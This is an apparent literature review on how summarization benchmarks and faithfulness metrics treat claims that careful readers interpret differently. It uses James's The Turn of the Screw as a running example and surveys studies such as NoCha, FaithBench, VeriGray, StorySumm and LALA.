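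GPT-4o did best, with 55.8% of pairs correct, and no model with openly available weights beat chance. In a check of 152 single claims, human readers labeled 97.4% correctly. A fairer comparison for that figure is GPT-4o's accuracy on single claims, which was about 77%. Models had the most trouble when the evidence was spread across a book. On a subset of pairs sorted by type of evidence, the proprietary models got 59.8% right when one or two sentences were enough, and 41.6% right when they had to reason over the whole book. Disputes about what a book means tend to depend on evidence from across the whole book. These results are from 2024 and are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

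NoCha rewards inference when all the evidence supports one conclusion. Nora Roberts's novel *Inheritance* has a friendly ghost, Clover, who plays music to cheer up the heroine and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. NoCha counts the claim that Clover is benevolent as true. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected it because the book never says so outright, and was marked wrong. The scoring seems right, because the book gives readers no reason to doubt that Clover is benevolent.

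"Quint's ghost appears on the tower" and "The governess only imagines Quint on the tower" would make a pair of the form that NoCha requires, but critics disagree about whether James's ghosts are real, so no answer key could satisfy both camps. Two of the researchers reviewed every pair and resolved cases where a claim seemed subjective or incorrect, so they would presumably have rewritten or dropped this one. This screening makes NoCha a better test of comprehension, but it also prevents NoCha from testing how a model handles disputed readings.

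Choosing new books has a similar drawback. It prevents models from relying on parametric memory, but critics have had little time to develop rival readings of a novel published last year. A researcher who wants well-documented disputes will usually have to use books already covered in the models' training data.

### Tests from 2026

*LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in summaries, using text from 29 Chinese novels and English chapters from BookSum. Half of the 600 test summaries contain errors, many of which the researchers had models insert. On the longest passages, which run to about 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek V4 Flash reached a balanced accuracy of 83%, GPT-5.2 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67%, where 50% is chance.

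*LongNovel*'s eight categories of error cover names, numbers, relationships, reversed logic, altered events, time order, causes and invented events, but not theme or meaning. The models' failures in checking summaries are more informative for disputed readings than their scores. Some models could not connect a series of specific actions or lines of dialogue to a correct generalization. Some also reported errors where a summary had only reworded the text. An account of what a novel means is a generalization from many actions and lines of dialogue, so a checker with these weaknesses might misjudge even an undisputed interpretation.

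*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of human and model summaries. It covers five models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources included serialized Chinese web novels, European Union legislation in 24 languages, scientific papers, news articles and recorded talks. Annotators saw the human summary and the five model summaries in random order, without knowing which was which. They ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. Human summaries scored higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT and Claude scored higher for coherence.

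When Liu and colleagues checked claims against the source alone, human summaries scored higher than the models' summaries for both novels and legislation. For the novels, the human summaries scored 0.84 out of 1 and the models' scored 0.77 to 0.79. For the legislation, the human summaries scored 0.85 and the models' scored 0.78 to 0.80. Newer models may have narrowed these gaps.

The prompts limit what these results can show about disputed readings. The prompt for novels forbids subjective evaluation, literary appreciation and speculation about the ending. The prompt for legislation forbids legal interpretations that are absent from the source, so a model that pointed out two possible readings of a clause would break the rules unless the law itself mentioned them. The legislation prompt does require the model to preserve the difference between "shall", "may" and "should", which matters in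 contested documents. But the annotators scored faithfulness as factual accuracy in general, so the published scores don't show how often a model turned a permission into an obligation.

Checking claims only against the source counts accurate background as unsupported if the source doesn't contain it. Liu and colleagues found that this method gave human summaries of the scientific papers a lower score (0.69) than the models' summaries (0.72 to 0.75), because the human writers had added such background. When the checkers could also search the web, the human score recovered.

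A sentence about how critics disagree over *The Turn of the Screw* is the same kind of background. A web search would confirm the disagreement, so the fairest of the three summaries could regain its missing point. But the search would not lower the score of the summary that states the hauntings as fact, because it would also find critics who think the ghosts are real. It might also raise the score of the summary that treats them as delusions, since Wilson's essay is easy to find. A checker that tests only whether each claim has support somewhere will accept both sides of the dispute.

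### What a score can show about a disputed reading

Claim-based scores can rule out some kinds of unfairness. A summary that scores well with readers who know the book probably hasn't invented a scene that favors one side. A good result on a test like NoCha would suggest that a model can follow evidence across a whole novel, which it must do before it can weigh that evidence. A model that loses track of who identified Quint, for example, can't present either side's case properly.

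These scores can't measure whether a model leaves open the questions that competent readers leave open. This is partly because an answer key needs one correct label per claim. Claims that divide readers make the labels less reliable, so designers have good reasons to remove them. Measuring interpretive faithfulness would require several readers per book, including some who disagree about its meaning, and a label for claims that are contested rather than wrong. Researchers have begun to examine ambiguous claims in short stories, with a benchmark called StorySumm. A test for whole books would also need to give more weight to the claims that are central to a dispute.

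The gap could also affect training. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers could eventually train models by rewarding summaries that automatic faithfulness judges rate highly. A judge that checked claims only against the source would penalize a model for mentioning that critics disagree, but probably not for stating that the governess's ghosts are real. A model trained that way could make fewer factual errors and still present more disputed readings as settled.

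## How do evaluators handle claims that careful readers judge differently?

Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is the Top Still Spinning?* that some claims have no single correct label. Their example is an amateur short story about an abduction by strange figures, which a model's summary describes as aliens. Many readers accept this description because aliens are the obvious explanation, while others reject it because the story never identifies the figures. Both groups have read the story carefully and have good reasons for their answers.

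Ordinary claim-based scoring cannot record disagreement between careful readers. If two of three readers accept the claim about aliens, a majority vote marks it as supported, just like a claim that nobody would question. Evaluators have tried deleting such claims, labelling them separately, rewriting them, and letting a reader choose more than one label. They have worked with short texts such as news passages, meeting transcripts, customer-service conversations and one-page stories, where the problem is similar to that of disputed readings in long texts. Nobody has yet tried these methods on a novel like *The Turn of the Screw*.

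### Deleting the claims that divide readers

In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of interpretive claims about customer-service conversations, such as why a customer chose an insurance plan. They measured agreement between two annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two people agree on 80% of claims when chance would produce 60%, kappa is 0.5.

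Without guidance, the annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.28. The team then wrote a guideline telling annotators to break each claim into small parts, find explicit mentions of concrete things like the plan, find at least implied evidence for feelings and choices, and check how the claim connects the parts. Kappa rose to 0.58, but it reached 0.82 only after the team removed the claims that still divided people. The team left 84 claims, about 17% of the total, out of the published benchmark. Of these, 31 concerned feelings and 53 concerned relations such as causes. One disputed claim said a customer was frustrated, when the source described the customer as "concerned" that a card hadn't arrived. Annotators disagreed about whether concern implied frustration.

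Shin and colleagues needed an answer key to test automatic judges, but the 0.82 describes only the claims that remained. Critics of James's *The Turn of the Screw* also disagree about feelings and causes, including whether the governess is infatuated with her employer and whether fright killed Miles.

Such claims also remain in published benchmarks. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, each paired with a document. Four models judged every statement, and people then reviewed 344 cases in which a model had disagreed with the benchmark's label and given reasons that looked sound. The reviewers found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all the statements) and 159 ambiguous statements (9.1%). The true share of ambiguous statements is probably higher, since people did not review the other 1,405 and an earlier filter had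 discarded many unclear ones.

When the team corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous statements, a small specialized checker called MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. On the ambiguous statements alone, OpenAI's o1 scored 9.4 out of 100 against the original labels, while a much smaller model scored 13.5. These statements were in the set because other strong models had given defensible answers that differed from the label, so o1's low score does not show that it handles ambiguity badly.

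### Labels for a gray area

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) kept the borderline cases and labeled them. A *hallucination* is content in a model's output that the source text does not support. FaithBench calls a hallucination *benign* if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would find it acceptable or welcome. Any other clear hallucination is *unwanted*. Content is *questionable* if it is unclear whether it is a hallucination, so readers may judge it differently.

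Eleven annotators, mostly specialists in detecting hallucinations, applied these labels to 660 summaries, ten for each of 66 passages. Most of the passages were between 106 and 380 words long, and the team chose cases on which automatic detectors disagreed. For the clear categories of consistent and unwanted, agreement was 0.748 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It fell to 0.58 when "questionable" became a third option. Bao and colleagues take the drop as evidence that borderline cases are subjective and need their own labels. The drop could also mean the labels are hard to apply, and the team acknowledges that agreement on both gray labels was low.

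Models ranked differently depending on whether gray-area hallucinations counted against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but tied for seventh when benign and questionable ones counted too. Someone who wants a summary to stay strictly within the text would therefore choose a different model than someone who welcomes helpful background.

The FaithBench label closest to a disputed reading is "questionable", which would seem to fit "Quint's ghost appears on a tower". But the label means only that people might differ. It would apply equally to a sentence with a badly placed modifier that an editor could easily fix and to a claim that critics have argued over for most of a century.

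Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, thought FaithBench's definitions were too vague and wrote formal ones for their own benchmark, VeriGray. Their definitions use D for the source document, E for world knowledge that isn't in the document, and s for a sentence of the summary. A set of statements *entails* a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever all the statements are true.

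| VeriGray label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D entails s, and every event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D |
| Implicitly-Supported | D entails s, but part of s has no direct equivalent in D |
| Contradicting | D entails that s is false |
| Out-Dependent | D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do |
| Fabricated | D does not contradict s, and D and E together do not entail it |
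| Ambiguous | Different interpretations of the language lead to different labels |

A seventh label, No-Fact, covers sentences such as "would you like to learn more?"

An article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, for example, mentions that he collected his sixth green jacket in 1986. A summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. The summary's sentence is Out-Dependent because a reader has to know that the Masters winner gets a green jacket. Another summary says that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007." The document supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move, so the sentence is Ambiguous.

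Ding and colleagues labeled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. About 74% were faithful, 15% unfaithful, 9% Out-Dependent and under 1% Ambiguous. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, compared with 3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for the small model Qwen3-8B. When the team asked models to assign the labels, even GPT-5 missed most of the Ambiguous and Out-Dependent sentences. Models tended to mistake Out-Dependent sentences for faithful ones.

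The Out-Dependent label would help with disputed texts, because it would separate a true sentence about critics' disagreements from an invented one. The definitions work less well for the readings themselves. An annotator who trusts the governess would label "the ghosts are real" Explicitly-Supported. An annotator who thinks the book leaves the question open would have to say that the text entails neither this sentence nor "the governess imagines the ghosts", and that world knowledge doesn't settle which is true. Both sentences would then get the label Fabricated, as would an invented claim that Flora grew up to be a painter. The Ambiguous label could record both readings, but Ding and colleagues reserve it for ambiguous language, and the governess's sentences are mostly clear.

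Formal definitions also leave annotators to decide which interpretations are plausible. One news passage reports Turkey's claim that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which a summary changed to "Syrian airspace". FaithBench's annotators all rejected the summary, but Ding and colleagues relabeled it as Ambiguous because of the word "its". FaithBench's annotators seem to have been right, since "its" most naturally refers to Turkey. A label for ambiguity can create false doubt if annotators count every interpretation that grammar allows.

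VeriGray also allows a summary to state a quoted claim as fact if the source names the person or organization quoted. Only anonymous quotations require the summary to show uncertainty. The rule suits an encyclopedia article, but a summary of a report on a trade dispute could present one minister's accusation as an established event, without attribution, and still earn a perfect score.

### Why "ambiguous" can mean 1% or 17%

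Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) use a broader definition in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*. A summary is ambiguous if, given the document, a reader can correctly interpret it in several ways that lead to opposite verdicts on whether it is faithful. A summary with two meanings is therefore not ambiguous if both are faithful.

Their taxonomy has 16 types in three main groups, plus a small remainder for other problems. In the first group, a summary sentence relies on reasoning that the document doesn't spell out. In the second, the sentence's meaning is unclear because it is vague or contains a phrase that can be read two ways. In the third, the summary removes or mixes up context, for instance by dropping a qualification or presenting a hypothetical case as fact.

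Several types resemble problems with disputed texts. In an example of *value-based inference*, a chief executive mocks a rival's phone at a conference, and some of the audience gasp while others chuckle uncomfortably. According to the summary, people widely viewed his conduct as unprofessional. Readers who value courtesy in business may think the document supports this, while those who don't may disagree. A summary of a parliamentary debate could easily contain the same kind of inference.

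Professional linguists applied the taxonomy to 770 sentences from summaries of meetings and marked 131 of them, or 17%, as ambiguous. Despite their training and detailed definitions, they often disagreed about whether a sentence was ambiguous. Their initial kappa was about 0.40, and it rose to about 0.73 after two experts reviewed every case. The gap between 17% here and under 1% in VeriGray comes partly from the different source texts, but the definitions probably matter more. Under VeriGray's definitions, some of the sentences that rest on unstated reasoning would count as Implicitly-Supported or Out-Dependent instead of ambiguous.

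Koupaee and colleagues also devised a way to find ambiguous sentences automatically. They assigned some copies of a model to argue that a summary was faithful and others to argue that it was not, whatever the evidence, and had them debate for up to three rounds. If both sides produced sound arguments, the model was to label the sentence ambiguous. This method reached a balanced accuracy of 71.4%, where 50% is chance. Asking the same model for a verdict 41 times and looking for a near-even split reached only 52.0%. The debate comes closer to testing whether a reading is disputed, because a dispute needs defensible arguments on each side, while inconsistent verdicts may only reflect confusion. But the researchers wanted to identify ambiguous sentences so they could remove them before scoring faithfulness.

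### StorySumm: missed errors and real disagreements

Fiction raises a further problem, because an author may leave something open on purpose. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) introduced the StorySumm benchmark, which has 32 stories by amateur writers on Reddit, averaging 767 words. Three early GPT and Claude models, up to GPT-4 and Claude 3, each summarized every story, producing 96 summaries with a total of 568 sentences.

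The 2024 work gives reason not to treat every disagreement as a matter of interpretation. Three freelancers hired through Upwork labeled each sentence and agreed almost perfectly, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.85. By their labels, 63.5% of the summaries were faithful. Three of the researchers then labeled the summaries separately, and a third group checked possible errors suggested by GPT-4. After the team merged the valid errors from all three methods, only 37.5% of the summaries were faithful.

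Many of the new errors were obvious once someone pointed them out. In one story, a man invites a woman to be his valentine and says her heart was his, then stabs her and carves it out. One summary described him as dreaming of finding love on Valentine's Day, and the first annotators missed the error. In another story, a woman makes advances to a man, who turns her down, and his husband calls her a Karen. The summary attributed both lines to the same man. The researchers agreed on 46% of the summaries before discussing them, and the discussion settled every case, so much of the initial disagreement must have come from oversight.

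Suggestions from a model could also create disputes that the text doesn't support. In one story, a character called Hope lives under a curse that a woman named Margaret placed on her father. The annotators accepted GPT-4's suggestion that a summary was wrong to call Hope a victim of the curse. The researchers overruled them because Hope says in the story that Margaret cursed her to this life. An evaluator who counted disagreements without reading the reasons would have recorded the claim as contested.

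For the 2025 study, Subbiah and colleagues gave each claim one of four statuses: supported, unsupported, ambiguous or not applicable. The last is for commentary, such as a sentence saying that the story is about love overcoming obstacles. Two of the researchers read the annotators' explanations, worked out why people had disagreed, and sorted the ambiguous claims into four types:

- *Wording*: the summary's words overlap in meaning with the story's but also allow other interpretations.
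- *Detail*: the summary assumes something minor that the story doesn't state.
- *Causation*: the summary skips an important step in how something came about.
- *Explicit*: the summary states outright what the author implied or deliberately left open.

A very short story from one of the team's prompts seems to illustrate the first three types. Shelly finds an injured squirrel, which her dog almost eats. She puts it in her pocket, gets advice from a vet, nurses it and releases it. "The dog's prey drive is activated" is a looser description of the dog almost eating the squirrel. "The little fluffy squirrel" adds a description. "She figures out how to nurse it back to health" leaves out the vet. The claim that the strange figures are aliens belongs to the fourth type. So would a statement that the top falls at the end of the film *Inception*. The hero spins the top to learn whether he is dreaming,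 and the film ends before the audience can see whether it falls.

To test whether these types divide readers, the team had Claude 3.5 rewrite claims, adding an ambiguity to some and removing one from others. All three annotators gave the same verdict on 56% of the versions meant to be objective, but on only 27% of those meant to be ambiguous. The researchers attributed the low agreement on the objective versions largely to annotator error.

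### Scoring a claim by rewriting it

Subbiah and colleagues' main proposal replaces the question "Is this claim supported?" with "How much would an editor have to change it?" They call the method the Ambiguity Rewrite Metric, or ARM. It works like this:

1. Treat each sentence of the summary as one claim, s.
2. Give a model the story, the whole summary and the claim. Tell it to rewrite anything ambiguous with as few changes as possible, or to repeat the claim word for word if nothing needs fixing.
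3. Compare the result, r, with the original. If r = s, the claim scores 1 and counts as objective. If the model changed it, the claim scores 0 and counts as ambiguous.
4. For a finer measure, count the word edits between s and r, or ask the model to explain its changes and count the separate points in the explanation.

Suppose a summary of James says "The ghost appears on a tower" and the model changes this to "A strange man appears on a tower". The claim scores 0, and the edit distance is three words (two replaced and one added). Unlike a "questionable" label, the rewrite shows which words were the problem and gives a safer version.

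ARM detected ambiguous claims only slightly better than a direct question did. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its balanced accuracy against the researchers' own labels was 69%, compared with 66% when the researchers gave the same model a few examples and asked whether each claim was objective. But the direct question had a higher macro F1, at 0.62 to ARM's 0.53.

The team showed three annotators either an original claim or its rewrite, within the summary, and asked whether it was faithful. All three gave the same answer for 36% of the originals and 57% of the rewrites. At least two called the claim faithful for 20% of the originals and 89% of the rewrites. When annotators saw both versions, they preferred the rewrite 77% of the time.

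These effects are large, but the sample seems small, since the published percentages match 16 of 44 originals and 27 of 47 rewrites. More than two-fifths of the rewritten claims still lacked full agreement. A rewrite can also gain agreement by claiming less. Nobody could object to "strange figures", but a summary that says only that doesn't tell a newcomer that most readers think of aliens. Similarly, a rewritten summary of James might become acceptable to both camps without mentioning their disagreement.

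The prompt also limits these results, because it includes an instruction to leave a sentence alone if it is "just interpretation of the story". This keeps the model from deleting every remark about theme. But a disputed claim such as "James shows a governess losing her mind" could count as just interpretation, and ARM would then give it a perfect score. Whether rewriting could correct one-sided summaries as well as measure ambiguity is a separate question.

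### Do people write less ambiguous summaries than models?

Subbiah and colleagues also had three graduate students in computer science each summarize five stories, 15 in all. Three annotators agreed on 76% of the 108 claims in these summaries and 73% of the claims in the models' summaries, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Human summaries therefore contain ambiguous claims too, since people also choose loose words and skip steps when they compress a story.

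This is a good reason not to blame a model for every claim that divides readers, but it doesn't show that models summarize as well as people. The human figure is based on 108 claims, which gives it a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points either way, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of fairness, because annotators may all share the same assumption. For a disputed novel, the natural comparison is a summary by someone who knows the criticism of it, not a computer science student's summary of a Reddit story.

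A second reason not to be alarmed is that, of the four types of ambiguity in the models' summaries, "wording" was the most common and "explicit" the rarest. Most of the trouble came from careless paraphrase, and relatively little from models deciding what the author had left undecided. If the same held for novels, summaries of James would blur minor details more often than they declared the ghosts real.

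StorySumm is poorly suited to showing that it holds for novels. In 2024, Subbiah and colleagues removed any story too ambiguous for them to agree on, which would probably have excluded a story like James's. The ambiguity labels also exclude commentary, although a summary often commits to one reading in its closing remark about what the story means. A page of amateur fiction also has less room than a novel for conflicting evidence. In any case, if a summary of James had ten loose paraphrases and one sentence declaring the ghosts real, "explicit" would be its rarest type, but that sentence would mislead a newcomer most.

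The team was less critical of explicit claims than of the other three types. It considered loose wording, assumed details and missing causes always undesirable because they obscure meaning. It thought an explicit interpretation might be acceptable in a summary meant to interpret as well as summarize. That is reasonable if readers can tell it is an interpretation, but readers who see only the summary often can't.

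### When people grade a whole summary

So far the labels have mostly applied to single sentences, but many benchmarks collect only one human verdict per summary. A summary is faithful only if every sentence is, so if each sentence is labeled 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful), the verdict should equal the lowest label. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people instead go by their overall impression. If only the second sentence of a three-sentence summary has an error, the labels are 1, 0 and 1. The summary should fail because the lowest label is 0, but the mean is 0.67, so a person going by overall impression may well pass it.

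Researchers had five models judge every sentence in four benchmarks with human verdicts, then calculated whether the human verdicts on the summaries correlated better with the minimum of the sentence labels or with the mean. On two benchmarks the mean did better for all five models. On the largest, with 20,000 summaries, the correlations for the most accurate model were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. On the other two benchmarks the mean did better for three of the five models, which is weaker evidence.

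The models' mistakes could have produced this pattern, because a single false alarm lowers the minimum to 0. The researchers checked 492 sentences by hand and found the models' error rates low enough to rule that out under their assumptions. They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed, and found that 61 were unfaithful.

Zhang and colleagues studied factual errors, mostly in short news summaries. If people treat a sentence that settles a dispute as they treat a factual error, they will usually pass a summary whose other sentences are accurate. A single verdict on a whole summary is therefore a poor way to find disputed readings. Enforcing the strict rule wouldn't solve the problem, because a summary that wrongly called Quint a gardener would fail along with one that declared him a ghost. FaithBench and StorySumm are less exposed to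 the bias because their annotators marked individual passages or sentences.

### Letting a reader choose both labels

All of these methods have to separate honest differences of interpretation from carelessness. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) adds a third source of variation, which arises when a person thinks two labels are both reasonable but may choose only one. The researchers write the observed labels as O = F(Eθ), where θ is the distribution of answers people would give if they were careful and could tick every label they found reasonable. E is the effect of their slips, and F is how they choose when the form allows only one answer.

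They tested the idea by having five commercial models judge whether online comments were toxic. The usual method compares each model with the single labels that people chose. It selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. The figure might differ for summaries, but the same problem arises whenever evaluators can choose only "supported" or "unsupported".

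Suppose two groups of ten critics are asked whether the ghosts in a novella are real, and each critic must answer yes or no. In the first group, five critics believe in the ghosts and five don't. In the second, all ten think the novella supports either answer, and five happen to choose each. The evaluator gets the same five-to-five vote from both groups. If critics may choose both answers, the first group still splits evenly, but all ten critics in the second choose both. A summary based on the first group should say that critics disagree about the ghosts, while one based on the second should say they agree that the book leaves the question open.

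## Do models settle what a story leaves open?

A direct test would have several models summarize a novel that critics interpret differently, then check how each summary handles each disagreement. As of December 2026, no such study seems to exist, although the materials for one are easy to find. For example, a researcher could check summaries of *The Turn of the Screw* against Dallas Baptist University's teaching page *James' The Turn of the Screw*, which lists the moments that divide the novella's interpreters. These include the circumstances of the governess's hiring, Miles's dismissal from school, and Mrs. Grose's reactions to the sightings of Quint.

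A few projects come close to this question. Bago, in *Comparing Human and AI Literary Summaries*, compares three human summaries of a Croatian children's novel with three by ChatGPT, but the comparison is quantitative and doesn't concern disputed readings. Delmonte, Marchesini and Busetto (2025), in *How ChatGPT’s Semantic Parrotting (Compared to Gemini’s) Impacts Text Summarization*, worked with excerpts from Patrick White's novel *The Solid Mandala*. The George Eliot Archive's *AI Analysis of George Eliot's Fiction* offers ChatGPT's summaries of Eliot's chapters. The archive sensibly notes that the project is not meant to "define or restrict interpretation", but the summaries could still do so.

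Anecdotes differ on whether models settle what a whole novel leaves open. In the blog post *The Savage Detectives VI*, a reader of Roberto Bolaño's novel remarks on how quickly ChatGPT jumped from description to interpretation, and wonders whether it was drawing on published criticism. But LLMpedia, an online encyclopedia written by language models, has an article on James's novella that describes the ghosts and the governess's sanity as open to interpretation. The models write without looking anything up, so the article probably reflects the book's reputation more than a fresh reading. Some critics would also object that James left nothing open.

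The rest of the evidence comes from short stories, brief passages and everyday situations. None of it involves a long text with documented rival readings.

### Authors judge summaries of their own stories

The best evidence on complete works of fiction is now old. For *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked nine skilled writers for short stories that had never appeared online. They received 25, the longest just under 9,900 tokens. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarized the stories, though Claude refused two, and the writers judged the summaries of their own work. No model could have learned a standard interpretation of these stories in training, because none existed.

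Subtext is meaning that a text implies without stating. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a study of whether models can communicate through subtext, gives the example of *Animal Farm*, in which George Orwell criticizes Stalin's rule without mentioning Stalin or the Soviet Union. A summary of such a book can get every event right and still miss the subtext.

The writers rated each summary from 1 to 4. For faithfulness, 44% of GPT-4's summaries got the top mark, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. The study's best-known finding, that all three models made faithfulness errors in more than half of their summaries, comes from these ratings. It may be slightly overstated, because a writer could give the second-best mark to a summary that was mostly accurate but had some unclear details.

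Seven of the writers also marked individual errors, 352 in all. Two types clearly involve interpretation: analysis that the story doesn't support (104 errors) and mistakes about what a character thought or felt (23). Llama, which had to read the longer stories in chunks, made 70 of the 104 unsupported analyses, and GPT-4 and Claude made the other 34. These errors were partly due to the prompt, which asked for "some analysis of the story". A request for the plot alone might have produced fewer.

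Some of the errors were simple misreadings. In one story, the line "The cold settled into me" implies that the narrator dies at a summit, but in the summary the narrator decides to stay there. Other errors made a story more conventional than it was. Claude missed a narrator's attraction to a man called Arkady, despite clues such as "I felt warm in the cheeks". Subbiah and colleagues thought it had assumed that the characters were heterosexual and monogamous. One writer complained that another summary relied on a "hypernormative interpretive framework".

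The example in which a model comes closest to settling a reading has an unreliable narrator. He claims to want a "small, normal life", and later says of a woman he has met, "I think she's just like me. She loves traveling." In GPT-4's summary, the two share a desire for a simple life. Nothing in the story shows that she wants one, and a careful reader would doubt that he does. GPT-4 dropped "I think" and reported his opinion as fact. A summary of James would make a similar mistake if it reported as fact the governess's belief that Quint is looking for Miles.

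Ten of the 25 stories had unreliable narrators, and all three models scored lower on these. On the four-point scale, the gap was 0.40 points for Claude and less than 0.2 for the other two. With so few stories, gaps of this size could be due to chance. But they fit one writer's comment that a summary had partly missed a "second layer" in which the narrator "is not really to be trusted".

An author is a good judge of what a story was meant to imply. E. D. Hirsch, who argued that a text means what its author intended, would probably have approved of asking writers to judge summaries of their own stories. But this method can't show whether a summary is fair to rival readings, because an unpublished story has no critics. The writers also didn't always limit a story's meaning to what they had intended. One was delighted by a summary because "it did analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done!"

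In *Can AI Understand Literature?* (Young, 2026), a news article about an award for the study, the study's lead author, Melanie Subbiah, calls even the best model "essentially a coin flip" for reliable analysis of a given story. She was describing models from 2023. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with newer models, so the evidence about those comes from other tasks.

### A familiar reading instead of the words

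The most recent of these, *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), tests models on literary and linguistic analysis. Seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars wrote 236 open-ended questions, each with an ideal answer. Seventeen models answered the questions, and human experts scored each answer from 0 to 2. The team converted the average scores to percentages.

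Claude Fable 5 came first with 72.3%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59.9%. The averages for all 17 models were much lower and varied by question type. A question could belong to more than one type.

| Type of question | Questions | Average score, all 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77 | 45.3% |
| Linguistics | 177 | 39.2% |
| Textuality (literature, historical texts, tests of attention to wording) | 96 | 36.9% |
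| Literary analysis only | 40 | 35.1% |
| Word meaning only | 37 | 31.3% |
| Misleading premises and altered wording only | 20 | 25.4% |

These averages understate what good models can do, because they include small models and two base models, which were not trained to answer questions and scored under 3%. But the top three models were also uneven when the experts scored each skill a question required, earning full credit 73% of the time in logic and 53% in textuality.

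Foster and colleagues describe models repeatedly offering a familiar interpretation without attending closely to the wording. One question quotes Othello's speech about his wife, Desdemona, which begins "Excellent wretch! Perdition catch my soul, / But I do love thee", and asks how it shows his jealous suspicions of her. Othello has no such suspicions yet when he makes the speech. The ideal answer cites Samuel Johnson's explanation that "wretch" was a term of great tenderness. The 17 models earned 29% of the available credit, so at least seven of them got none.

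Othello is famous for his jealousy, so a model could answer from the play's reputation. It may also be relying on memory of the text, since *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) found that for *Hamlet* and some other classics, summaries from memory often beat summaries from the full text. But the question asserts that Othello is suspicious, and some models may have accepted that. The two explanations are hard to separate here. The second would also matter for summaries, because a user might ask for a summary of James's novella that explains the governess's madness.

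The *Othello* question has a settled answer, so it tests whether a model will accept a false reading. Another LALA question comes closer to testing whether a model will leave an ambiguity open. One speaker announces a lot of backstory, and the other replies, "Drop the lore man." This could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out", and an answer had to give both meanings for full credit. The models earned 12% of the available credit, so at least 13 of the 17 got none. DeepSeek R1 answered that the listener was impatient and didn't want to hear the backstory. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that the listener was friendly and wanted to hear everything. It mentioned the other meaning of "drop" but dismissed it.

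The two models read the same line in opposite ways, which is good evidence that at least one was too confident. The 12% is less reliable, because the average was 44% when the team reworded the question several times and had GPT-5.6 Sol score the new answers. The rewording, the new answers or a more lenient judge could each explain the difference. Gemini's answer is also defensible, because "drop the lore" is common slang for "share the backstory", and some readers would not find the line ambiguous.

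LALA has other weaknesses as a guide to disputed readings. Each answer got only one human score, the experts could see which model had written it, and the ideal answer usually came from a single contributor. The task is also very different from summarizing a novel. A typical question includes a sentence or a short passage and specifies where to look. A model summarizing *Othello* would have to identify, without that guidance, that the speech comes before the jealousy.

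### Gaps and doubtful narrators

A model has to recognize that a text doesn't answer a question before it can leave that question open. Pichler and Pagel (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Humanities Theory Alignment in Large Language Models* with two complete short stories in German, Arthur Schnitzler's "Amerika" and Wolfgang Borchert's "Das Brot". They used the critic Wolfgang Iser's idea of a *gap*, a connection that the text leaves readers to supply. They asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, to label statements about the stories as true, false or not articulated.

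Choosing among three labels was substantially harder for the models than judging whether statements were true or false, partly because a guess among three succeeds less often than a guess between two. The models tended to do better when the prompt just listed the labels than when it explained Iser's theory. Developers therefore can't assume that adding literary theory to a prompt will make a model more careful about what a story leaves unsaid.

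The task resembles a disputed reading more than most tasks do, because "not articulated" is the right label for some questions that readers argue about. But the Iser test had only 60 statements, and Pichler and Pagel kept only those they agreed on. They would probably have dropped a statement like "Quint's ghost appears on the tower", because critics disagree about it.

That disagreement depends on how far to trust the governess, and researchers have also tested whether models can identify unreliable narrators. Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, collected 817 first-person texts, including snippets of fiction, blog posts, Reddit posts and hotel reviews. People with degrees in English literature or similar training labeled each text for three kinds of unreliability:

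- The narrator shows verbal signs of uncertainty or bias, such as "it was so long ago, it's hard to remember".
- Another character contradicts the narrator, or the narrator describes having been unreliable in the past and shows no sign of change.
- The narrator fits a familiar type of unreliable character: a naïf, a madman, a rogue or a clown.

Six models then assigned the labels, some with extra training or examples. They were graded by an F1 score out of 100 that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. The best averages across the four kinds of text were 64 for verbal signs, which depend on the narrator's choice of words, 36 for contradictions and 31 for the narrator's character type. Most of the models were small and all are now old, so the order of difficulty is more informative than the scores.

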